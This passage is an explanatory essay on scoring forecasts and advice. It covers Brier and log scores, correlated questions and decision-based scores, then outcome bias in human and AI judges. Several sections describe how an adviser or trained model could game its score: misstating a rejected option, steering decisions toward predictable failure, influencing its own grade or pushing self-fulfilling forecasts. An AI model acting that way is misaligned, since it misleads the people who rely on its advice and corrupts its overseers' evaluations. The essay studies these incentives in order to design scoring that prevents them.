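Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. The second understates the probability tenfold, but their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The expected penalty is the same for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. Under the log score, however, the expected penalty for saying 0.1% is 0.014, almost 90 times the expected penalty for saying 50.9%.

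In the 99% of cases where nothing happens, the rival's Brier score is better by 0.000099, and in the other 1% it is worse by 0.0179. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.0018, about 22 times its mean. By the earlier formula, (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)², an evaluator needs about 3,800 questions to tell the forecasters apart. Under the log score, the mean difference is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so the evaluator needs about 2,100 questions.

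The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when so few events happen. An exact binomial calculation gives about 3,000 questions for the Brier score and 1,400 for the log score. After 500 questions, the rival still has the better Brier score 12% of the time and the better log score 4% of the time.

The two forecasters' Brier scores are equal if the event happens in 0.55% of cases, halfway between their forecasts, while their log scores are equal at 0.39%. The true rate of 1% is further from 0.39% than from 0.55%, so the evaluator needs fewer questions to tell the forecasters apart with the log score. If the rival were right and the true rate were 0.1%, the Brier score would need fewer questions.

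Even rarer events require much more data. Serafini and colleagues compare two models of an event whose true probability is 0.1%, where one model assigns the true probability and the other assigns a third of it. With 10,000 observations, an evaluator using confidence intervals would be unable to choose between them 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% of the time under the log score.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score can favour the more dangerous of two wrong forecasts. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than one of 25%, because it is closer. The Brier score is still proper, since a forecast of 10% would score better than either, but developers usually have to choose among imperfect forecasters. The log score would rule out the 0% forecast by giving it an expected score of minus infinity.

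The tail index of a forecast of loss size describes how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger, and so how likely the worst losses are. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by tail index. Two forecasts with different tail indices can have expected scores that are arbitrarily close.

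### Outcomes that share a cause

All these counts assume independent questions. If n questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation r, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent questions. A hundred questions in a single group with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more questions to the group barely helps, because a single group cannot provide more evidence than 1/r independent questions.

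*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit this. Someone in 2023 who is asked about US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had won.

For example, suppose each of many policies has a 90% chance of passing if candidate A wins and a 10% chance if candidate B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% for each policy and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% for each expects to score 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins. The gambler's average is 0.41, so the honest forecaster still has the better expected score, as properness guarantees. But the gambler has about a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin, whether there are a hundred policies or ten thousand.

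The same thing can happen by accident in training. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, uses questions from a period that includes the 2024 US presidential election. Some of the answers probably depended on who won, and a model trained on them could learn to expect whatever usually follows that candidate's victory. Developers would need questions from several elections to find out whether it had learned anything more general.

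### From a good probability to a good decision

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing. An inspection costs 1 and would prevent a failure that costs 500, so the operator should inspect whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2%. The next table shows how much worse the expected scores of three forecasts are than those of the true probability, and what happens if the operator believes each forecast.

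| Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss | Operator's decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 | Do not inspect | 5 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | Inspect | 1 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | Inspect | 1 |

Both scoring rules rank the 0.1% forecast above the 10% forecast, although only the 0.1% forecast leads to a bad decision. More data would only make an evaluator more confident in this ranking.

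This happens because each score averages over many possible decisions. Suppose each decision maker acts when the forecast is above some threshold t, and loses t from a false alarm and 1 − t from a missed event. The Brier score is twice their average loss if their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 0.1% forecast misleads only those with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, less than a hundredth of the range, while the 10% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 1% and 10%. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, but not enough to reverse the ranking here.

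Developers can choose other weights. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five rules, including one that concentrates on low probabilities, and finds that training with different strictly proper rules can produce different forecasters.

Developers who know the stakes can base the score on the decision the forecast informs. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes the general method, which is to take the action that would be best if the forecast were true and use the resulting loss as the score. Any score built this way is proper. For the dam, such a score would correctly rank the 10% forecast above the 0.1% forecast.

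However, this score isn't strictly proper. Forecasts of 0.3% and 90% both lead to an inspection, so they receive the same score. If inspections later became ten times more expensive, the operator should inspect only above 2%, and the forecasts of a model trained on the old decision might not show whether the true probability was above or below that threshold. Adding a fraction of the Brier score to the decision-based score would make the total strictly proper while keeping extra weight on the inspection decision.

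To score a forecast, someone must eventually observe whether the event happens. If an operator inspects a dam and repairs it, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

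## Scoring advice that changes which outcome is observed

As with the inspected dam, a decision maker sees only the outcome of the action they take. The advice helps determine that action, so the adviser influences which outcome it is scored on.

According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most of the literature on proper scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts but not for advice, which is meant to change what people do.

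### Gaining by running down the better option

Suppose a company can launch a product in Spain, where it has a 60% chance of success, or in Norway, where it has a 10% chance. An adviser who knows these chances gives the company a forecast for each country. The company launches where the forecast is higher and computes the Brier score of only that country's forecast.

| Adviser's forecasts | Company's choice | Chance of success | Adviser's expected Brier score |
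|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 60%, Norway 10% | Spain | 60% | 0.24 |
| Spain 5%, Norway 10% | Norway | 10% | 0.09 |

The adviser gets a much better score by understating Spain's chances. Nobody checks the false forecast, because the company doesn't launch in Spain. After many such decisions the adviser would look perfectly calibrated, since it states the true probability for every launch that takes place.

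An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p is near 0 or 1, so the adviser gains by steering the company towards predictable results, including predictable failure. If the company is choosing between two options whose chances of success add up to less than 100%, the adviser gains by persuading it to reject the one more likely to succeed. The chances always add up to less than 100% when both options will probably fail.

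Training on old questions doesn't directly reward a model for influencing decisions to improve its score, because the decisions were made before it gave its forecast. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a model could still end up doing this. The model might search for the answer with the best expected score, or developers might select among models whose forecasts had already influenced decisions. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it is deployed and can affect the outcome.

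### Why every action needs some chance of being taken

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They showed that no scoring rule can make complete honesty strictly optimal when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, or follows any other rule without randomness. Under such rules, the adviser can slightly misstate its forecast for a rejected action without changing its score.

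A decision maker might settle for an adviser that gets the best action chosen and is honest about that action. Hudson explains that even this is impossible if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and log scores do. It becomes possible if the rule favours success. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes Othman and Sandholm's solution, which gives a score of 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. This is the negative Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser expects a score of p², which is 0.36 for Spain and 0.01 for Norway, so it prefers the company to choose Spain.

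The bonus doesn't help in a decision market, where traders take turns to revise a shared forecast for each action and each trader earns the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. Both scores include the bonus, so it cancels out. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers looks more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because she left B's forecast unchanged. If she instead reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and the trader expects to profit from correcting A's forecast.

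Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever the decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why markets need this condition. If there is no chance of a launch in Norway, and two advisers disagree only about Norway, any given report has the same expected score for both of them. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't be honest for both. With a single adviser, the rule can still be strictly proper when some forecasts rule an action out, but only if there are always arbitrarily similar forecasts that leave every action possible.

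### Dividing the score by the probability

Even if the decision maker randomizes, the adviser's expected score still depends most on the forecasts that are most likely to be tested. Dividing each score by the probability with which the decision maker took that action corrects this, a method known as inverse-probability weighting. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the score on the graded question by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded them all.

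Suppose the company launches in the country with the higher forecast 99% of the time and in the other 1% of the time. The company multiplies the score by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, in the likely case and by 100 in the unlikely one. The probabilities and multipliers cancel, so the adviser's expected total is the sum of its expected Brier scores for the two countries. Honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Forecasting 5% for Spain adds (0.60 − 0.05)² = 0.30 to that total, even though the company would then launch in Spain only 1% of the time.

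The weighting makes the rewards much noisier. If an action has a 1% chance of being tried, its forecast receives 100 times the usual score in 1% of cases and nothing in the rest. The average score is unchanged, but the average squared score rises by a factor of 0.01 × 100² = 100. In the earlier example of two advisers whose Brier scores differed by 0.01, an evaluator needed 784 questions to tell which was better. For an action with a 1% chance of being tried, the evaluator would need about 79,000 decisions, because only one in a hundred would test the forecasts.

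Capping the multiplier reduces this noise but can bring back the original incentive. With a cap of 20, the expected total in the Spain and Norway example is 0.26 for honesty and 0.20 for saying that Spain has a 5% chance, so the adviser would again do better by misleading the company.

The decision maker must also sometimes take an action that everyone thinks is worse. In the example, this lowers the company's chance of success by only half a percentage point on average, which may be acceptable in exchange for honest forecasts. Taking the worse action would be hard to justify when the decision is whether to go to war. Hudson doubts that people can commit themselves to taking very bad actions at random, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Reducing the chance of the bad action makes the multiplier larger, and *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the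 decision maker's worst-case payment to traders grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

Some evidence suggests that learning systems respond to these incentives. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision maker choosing between two urns of hidden types. Several agents, each with private clues about the urns, took turns revising a shared forecast and learned by policy gradient. When the decision maker chose randomly and the scores were weighted, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always took the urn that looked best, they learned to manipulate the forecasts, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. These agents were far simpler than language models, so the result shows that training can produce such manipulation but not how common it would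 be.

### Giving the adviser a share of the result

If randomizing is unacceptable, the decision maker can stop scoring forecasts for every action and pay the adviser for good results instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that this is essentially the only way to elicit the best recommendation when the decision maker always follows it. They imagine selling the adviser shares in the project at a rising price. Suppose one share pays 1 if the launch succeeds, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the adviser buys up to a whole share. An adviser who gives Spain a 60% chance will buy 0.6 of a share, paying 0.18 in total and expecting to receive 0.36. Its expected profit is 0.18, compared with 0.005 for the Norwegian launch. The adviser therefore recommends Spain, and the amount it buys reveals its forecast.

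When there are more than two possible outcomes, this method reveals only the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any extra reward for predicting something else, such as the variance of the result or the chance of a particular disaster, would give the adviser an incentive to recommend actions whose results are easy to predict. A company would therefore need another source to learn how risky a recommendation is.

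The reward must also reflect everything the decision maker cares about. Hudson objects that people struggle to write down their values so completely, and that some outcomes might change those values or keep people from reporting them honestly. A share of the profit is also an outcome-based reward, so it has the usual problems of luck, delay and hidden risks.

When there are several advisers, none can be allowed to bet against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. Credit is also hard to divide, because advisers must earn the same expected reward for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value, even if only one changes the decision.

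*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a different conflict, in which the adviser has a personal stake in the decision. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes that the mayor compensate the forecaster for the lost benefit when she chooses the park, and then apply an ordinary proper scoring rule.

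For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and a booking is worth 0.1 to the forecaster, measured in Brier points. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% loses about 0.01 in expected score by saying slightly more than 50%, but gains 0.1 from the booking. If the mayor adds 0.1 to the forecaster's score whenever she chooses the park, the forecaster no longer cares about the venue. She has to know roughly how large the stake is, because if she underestimates it by 0.02, the forecaster is still tempted to exaggerate when its true belief is within about 14 percentage points of the threshold. The mayor also has to see whether it rains whichever venue she chooses, so the scheme wouldn't help the company that can launch in only one country.

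### Making advisers compete

Hudson proposes asking at least two advisers and rewarding each one with the difference between its score and the average score of the others. If one adviser steers the company from Spain to Norway, every adviser's forecast becomes easier and its expected Brier score improves by 0.15. The differences stay the same, so the adviser gains nothing by steering.

The company launches in the country that receives the highest forecast from any adviser. If both advisers say 5% for Spain and 10% for Norway, either can gain by telling the truth about Spain, because the company would then launch there and the honest adviser's expected Brier score would be better than its rival's by 0.30. If one adviser instead claims 90% for Norway, the company launches there, and the other adviser's expected score is better by 0.64 if it says 10%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium,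 where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report, the company takes the best action and all the advisers are honest about that action.

This works without randomizing, and nobody has to turn the company's values into a reward formula. But the proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one model could easily share a mistake about Spain, and then neither would know enough to profit by correcting the other. Forecasts for the rejected action also remain mostly untested. Hudson can make complete honesty strictly optimal by having the company choose an action on which the advisers disagree, but that version depends even more on the assumption of perfect knowledge. In a toy environment, training on the competitive reward improved the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

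### Keeping advice away from its own grade

All these methods assume that someone records the result correctly. An adviser who can influence that record has an easier way to earn a high score than giving good advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a customer who wants to move a working computer system and asks a language model to read the bids, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A provider whose bid persuasively describes what success would look like might influence both the model's choice of provider and its later judgment of the work.

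Della Penna proposes that advice may shape the decision, but the label that grades the advice must come from a separate source, such as hidden tests, later audits or the customer's acceptance of the work. The training loop in *Future-as-Label* already had a similar separation, because the model that resolved the questions was never given the forecasts.

The separation is rarely perfect, so Della Penna works out how much leakage an honest adviser's incentives can survive. Let γ be the amount by which faithful advice beats any alternative in expected payment when the label is clean, and D the most the adviser could gain from influencing the decision itself. L is the largest difference that the label can make to the payment. The leakage, ε, is the most that the adviser's own report can change the probability of any set of labels once the decision is fixed. Faithful advice remains best if

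γ > D + 2Lε.

For example, if payments run from 0 to 1, leakage is 5%, and D is 0.04, γ must be above 0.14. Half of the 2Lε allows for an adviser who manipulates its own grade, and the other half allows for one who panders to a biased evaluator. Larger payments can outweigh D but not leakage, because multiplying payments by ten multiplies both γ and L by ten. Basing a randomly chosen half of all payments on a label produced without the adviser's report would halve the leakage.

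This proposal protects an incentive for faithful advice but doesn't create one, so it has to be combined with another method. It also doesn't prevent advisers from colluding or improve a poor evaluator.

### Forecasts that bring about their own truth

Hiding a forecast from the grader does not help if the forecast changes the event itself. Suppose a well-known adviser publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and worried depositors withdraw their money in response. The bank's chance of failure is 20% if the adviser forecasts 0%, and it rises by 0.75 percentage points for each percentage point in the forecast.

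| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the 80% forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. But the adviser scores best by forecasting 100%, which is inaccurate and makes the bank more likely to fail. Hudson warns that an adviser rewarded this way would push events towards whatever outcome is easiest to predict.

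Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence on the event, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the best report as close as they like to a fixed point. They prove that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. It constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it, in a model where the user can carry out audits.

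A model's forecast also depends on how the model learns. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some other standards of optimality do lead to fixed points. One of these, performative stability, requires a forecast to be the best response to the probabilities it produces, treating those probabilities as fixed. In the bank example, a model that repeatedly adjusted its forecast to match the latest failure rate would approach 80%, whereas a model that anticipated the depositors' reaction when choosing its forecast would say 100%.

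### Conditional and causal questions

A decision maker can remove some of this influence by asking what will happen if they take each possible action. Forecasts for the actions not taken still go untested, and the question is ambiguous because it can be read as conditional or causal.

Alexander illustrates the difference with an election. Someone who asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win probably wants to know whether a Democratic victory would harm it. But a bad economy may cause the Democrats to win, by making a Republican president unpopular, and then continue after the election. The next table gives invented figures for a case in which the winner has no effect on the economy.

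| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy is 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if the Republicans win. A proper scoring rule will reward exactly these forecasts, and more elections would confirm them, but it would be a mistake to use them to decide how to vote.

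Business advice has the same problem. If companies tend to buy rivals when their own sales are falling, a model trained on past acquisitions may correctly predict poor results after a purchase, but that prediction doesn't show whether the purchase caused them.

A forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by including more conditions. In the table, once the forecaster knows whether the economy was weak before the election, the winner makes no difference to the forecast. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables create 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. Adding conditions works only if the forecaster includes the variables that matter. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

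AI systems may also be weaker on conditional questions in general. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters but expected them to improve gradually. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed.

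Randomizing the decision would make the conditional and causal answers agree. If the company chose between Spain and Norway by lottery, the state of its sales couldn't affect the choice, so any systematic difference in results would come from the choice itself. From the same lottery that gives the adviser a reason to be honest about both countries, the company could also learn what each launch causes. The drawback is also the same, since the company would sometimes launch in the wrong country.

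## How human evaluators reward luck

When no formula can score a piece of advice, developers can ask people to grade it, or train an AI judge to imitate those grades. But people who know how a decision turned out tend to grade it by the result, even when they also know everything the decision maker knew. A model trained on such grades would be rewarded for luck, even though the developers never computed its reward from outcomes.

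### The same operation with two endings

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with severe chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

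Across seven pairs of cases like this, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions of every case, placed far apart in the list. This design makes small effects easier to detect, but it probably understated this one because many students remembered and repeated their earlier rating. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%.

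Participants might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles, in which they told 40 participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided each outcome. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

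Results also affected whom people trusted with later decisions. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing which of two decks to draw from, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown share of red cards. Some participants read that the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then from the half-red one. If both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again, and 1 became less willing. If both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the classmate decided better in the losing case, because switching away from the mystery deck makes sense after a black card but not after a red one.

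After their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision, and seven said they shouldn't. Those seven had still shown outcome bias, as had all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The last column of the table shows the gap in ratings divided by their typical spread.

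| Who chose the operation | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, but they come from a single scenario. The corresponding gaps in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, though the two sets of figures are hard to compare because the design changed.

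Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success, though the estimate is imprecise because the group was so small. The majority's answers suggest that many raters would grade by results on purpose unless developers told them not to.

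### Executives and the price of oil

Company boards have more at stake than survey participants, and oil companies offer a good test of whether boards separate luck from skill, because no executive controls the world oil price. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) describes an influential 2001 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which found that oil industry chief executives' pay rose as much when a company gained value from higher oil prices as when it gained value for other reasons. Davis and Hausman found a similar pattern at 78 US oil and gas companies between 1992 and 2016, where a 10% rise in oil prices was associated with a 2% rise in executive pay.

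Boards' own judgment may add to the effect. Davis and Hausman cite a pay consultant who looked at 32 large producers after the oil price crash of 2015. Half had used discretion or subjective assessments to pay smaller bonuses than their formulas implied.

It's less clear that the boards were making a mistake. In the standard theory, shareholders should remove the effect of oil prices from pay, because it makes pay riskier without giving executives more reason to work hard. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that executives had gained influence over their own pay. Davis and Hausman found a larger effect where more insiders sit on the board, which fits this explanation. But a board might pay more when oil is expensive because the company then needs more effort from its executives. LSE Business Review's *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* describes a model in which paying for luck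 can raise profits if good luck today makes good luck tomorrow more likely. Boards set pay partly to influence what executives do next, so pay for luck is weaker evidence of outcome bias than luck's effect on ratings of past decisions.

Economists also disagree about whether boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. If boards do, executives have a reason to take risks, as they do under the performance fees discussed earlier. If good and bad luck change pay equally, luck makes pay noisier without giving executives this reason to take risks.

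Davis and Hausman found that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. But Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, looked for this asymmetry across US industries in more than 200 ways and concluded that there was none. They could reproduce the best-known earlier result, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Ning, Zhong and Chen (2024), in *CEO compensation risk and pay for luck asymmetry*, did find an asymmetry, though it was weaker after 2006.

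Even if pay does respond more to good luck than to bad luck, boards may not be making a mistake. *CEO Wage Dynamics* (Taylor, 2013) treats changes in pay as responses to news about an executive's ability. Taylor estimates that chief executives capture about half of the surplus from good news and bear none of the loss from bad news, and that they accept lower pay in return for this insurance. Boards can also punish bad luck through dismissal instead of pay. Davis and Hausman cite evidence that chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs when their whole industry does badly.

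### Forecasters famous for one bold call

Evaluators can also reward luck by remembering only the most impressive successes. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

Poor forecasters make more extreme predictions. Suppose the economy booms in 5 years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a boom in 3 of the 100 years and is right in 2 of them. A reckless forecaster, who NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* would describe as overreacting to signals, predicts a boom in 30 years and is right in 3. The careful forecaster is wrong in 4 years altogether and the reckless one in 29. But if the two types are equally common, 60% of the people who correctly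 predicted any given boom are reckless.

Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes survey data covering three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Sung Won Sohn was one of the few forecasters to predict a rise in inflation that the consensus missed. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

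Three years is a short record, and an unpopular prediction can come from real insight. The remedy is to score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the forgettable ones. In the example, an evaluator who did this would easily identify the careful forecaster.

### When a result is real evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results can be reasonable when the decision maker had private information. For example, a physician may have noticed something during an examination that was never written down. They add that outcomes are particularly useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew. Their own experiments gave participants all the relevant information, so this justification did not apply.

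Bayes' rule shows how much an outcome should change an evaluator's judgment of a decision. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the decision was careless by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome after a careless decision divided by its probability after a careful one.

Suppose half of all decisions to operate come from careful physicians, who screen out frail patients, and half from careless physicians, who don't. The death rate is 4% among the careful physicians' patients and 12% among the careless physicians'. After a death, the likelihood ratio is 0.12/0.04 = 3, so the probability that the physician was careless rises from 50% to 75%. After a survival, the ratio is 0.88/0.96 = 0.92, and the probability falls only to 48%. About 13 survivals would cancel out one death.

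So a rare disaster can be a good reason to investigate, while a single success deserves almost no credit. If the evaluator already knows that this patient's risk was 8%, the likelihood ratio is 1 for either outcome, and the result should not change the rating. People in the bypass case knew the risk, yet their ratings moved by a standard deviation.

The outcomes of strategic advice are usually less informative than those of this surgery. Suppose a skilled adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and an unskilled adviser's 50% of the time, and the evaluator initially considers the two types equally likely. The next table shows how slowly the evaluator should become confident that an adviser is skilled if, after the first recommendation, the adviser succeeds exactly 60% of the time.

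| Independent recommendations | Successes | Probability that the adviser is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% |

One defence of judging advisers by outcomes is that they may have known things the evaluator didn't. This defence may be weaker for an AI adviser than for a physician, because developers can record every document the model retrieved and give the evaluator the same file. But they can't share everything the model learned in training, and its written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. Outcomes are therefore still of some use in checking advice that merely sounds good.

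### Judging the decision without the result

Telling evaluators to judge the process doesn't remove the bias. Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, and outcomes still affected the ratings. One possible reason is that a result draws attention to the arguments it supports, so the 8% risk looks more important after the patient dies. When participants rated the importance of each argument, this pattern appeared for only some kinds of decision, so it is at most part of the explanation.

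A stronger prompt may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced it by drawing raters' attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

How much the outcome sways people's judgments also depends on the wording of the question and on who made the decision. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) asked people to judge humans, companies and robots, varying what each one knew and whether harm followed. People judged how wrong the action was mainly by what the decision maker knew, and the outcome made little difference. But they blamed robots less when harm occurred than when it didn't. Results from studies of human physicians may therefore be a poor guide to how people would grade an AI.

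The surest way to keep a result from swaying evaluators is to collect their grades before the outcome is known. This also prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know would give to that ending. After an event happens, an evaluator with this bias could fault a sensible 20% forecast of it for missing something "obvious", even while trying to ignore the result.

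It is unclear how much evaluators' grades would change if they didn't know the outcome. Baron and Hershey's first experiment and its replication both lacked a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so they can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Blind evaluators could also prefer confident or well-written advice, and they would lose any legitimate evidence the outcome gave about the advice's quality.

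### Whether AI judges share the bias

Few studies have tested language models directly for outcome or hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes a hindsight experiment with models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model estimates how likely an outcome is in an everyday situation. In separate conversations, it learns the outcome and estimates what it would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Higher estimates in those conversations would suggest hindsight bias, although a model might also remember the test items, which are public.

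Jhang mainly examines whether asking for several weighted estimates reduces such biases, and finds that it doesn't do so consistently. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of clinical timelines in the direction that hindsight bias would predict. Both studies are about how likely an event seemed rather than about grading a decision.

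Standard tests of AI judges concentrate on problems other than outcome bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 judges for nine known biases, but not for outcome bias. The closest of the nine was fallacy oversight, which *BiasScope* (2026) defines as looking only at whether the conclusion is correct and missing errors in the reasoning. An example is accepting the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits.

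Lukassen and colleagues used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result. They replaced the reasoning in the better answer with faulty reasoning but kept its conclusion, so a good judge should have switched to the other answer. Eight of the judges were typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The typical typed model lowered its probability for the altered answer by 83 percentage points, so these judges mostly noticed the fault. However, they could compare it with a sound answer, and errors in school mathematics are easier to confirm than errors in a merger plan.

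AI judges can also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models criticize two responses and then choose the better one. They counted a criticism as flawed if it didn't match a human's closely enough. Among correct choices, the criticism was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. These are older models. On mathematics problems, such mismatches were very rare.

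Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A model is unlikely to guess the solution to a hard equation, but it can guess which of two responses is better. Rewarding a judge only for correct choices would therefore reinforce some bad criticism. Yes-or-no forecasting questions also have only two answers, so a judge who graded forecasts by whether they were on the right side of 50% would have the same problem.

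Blinding is harder with an AI judge than with a person, because the judge's training data may include the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this by asking a model whether a company's result on a given date was up, down or unknown, without supplying any news. Llama 3.3 70B confidently recalled some results from before its December 2023 knowledge cutoff, and this recall disappeared for later dates. For older events, deleting the outcome from the prompt is therefore not enough, and the judge also needs a knowledge cutoff before the outcome, as does a forecaster trained on old questions.

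## Training experiments with outcomes as the reward

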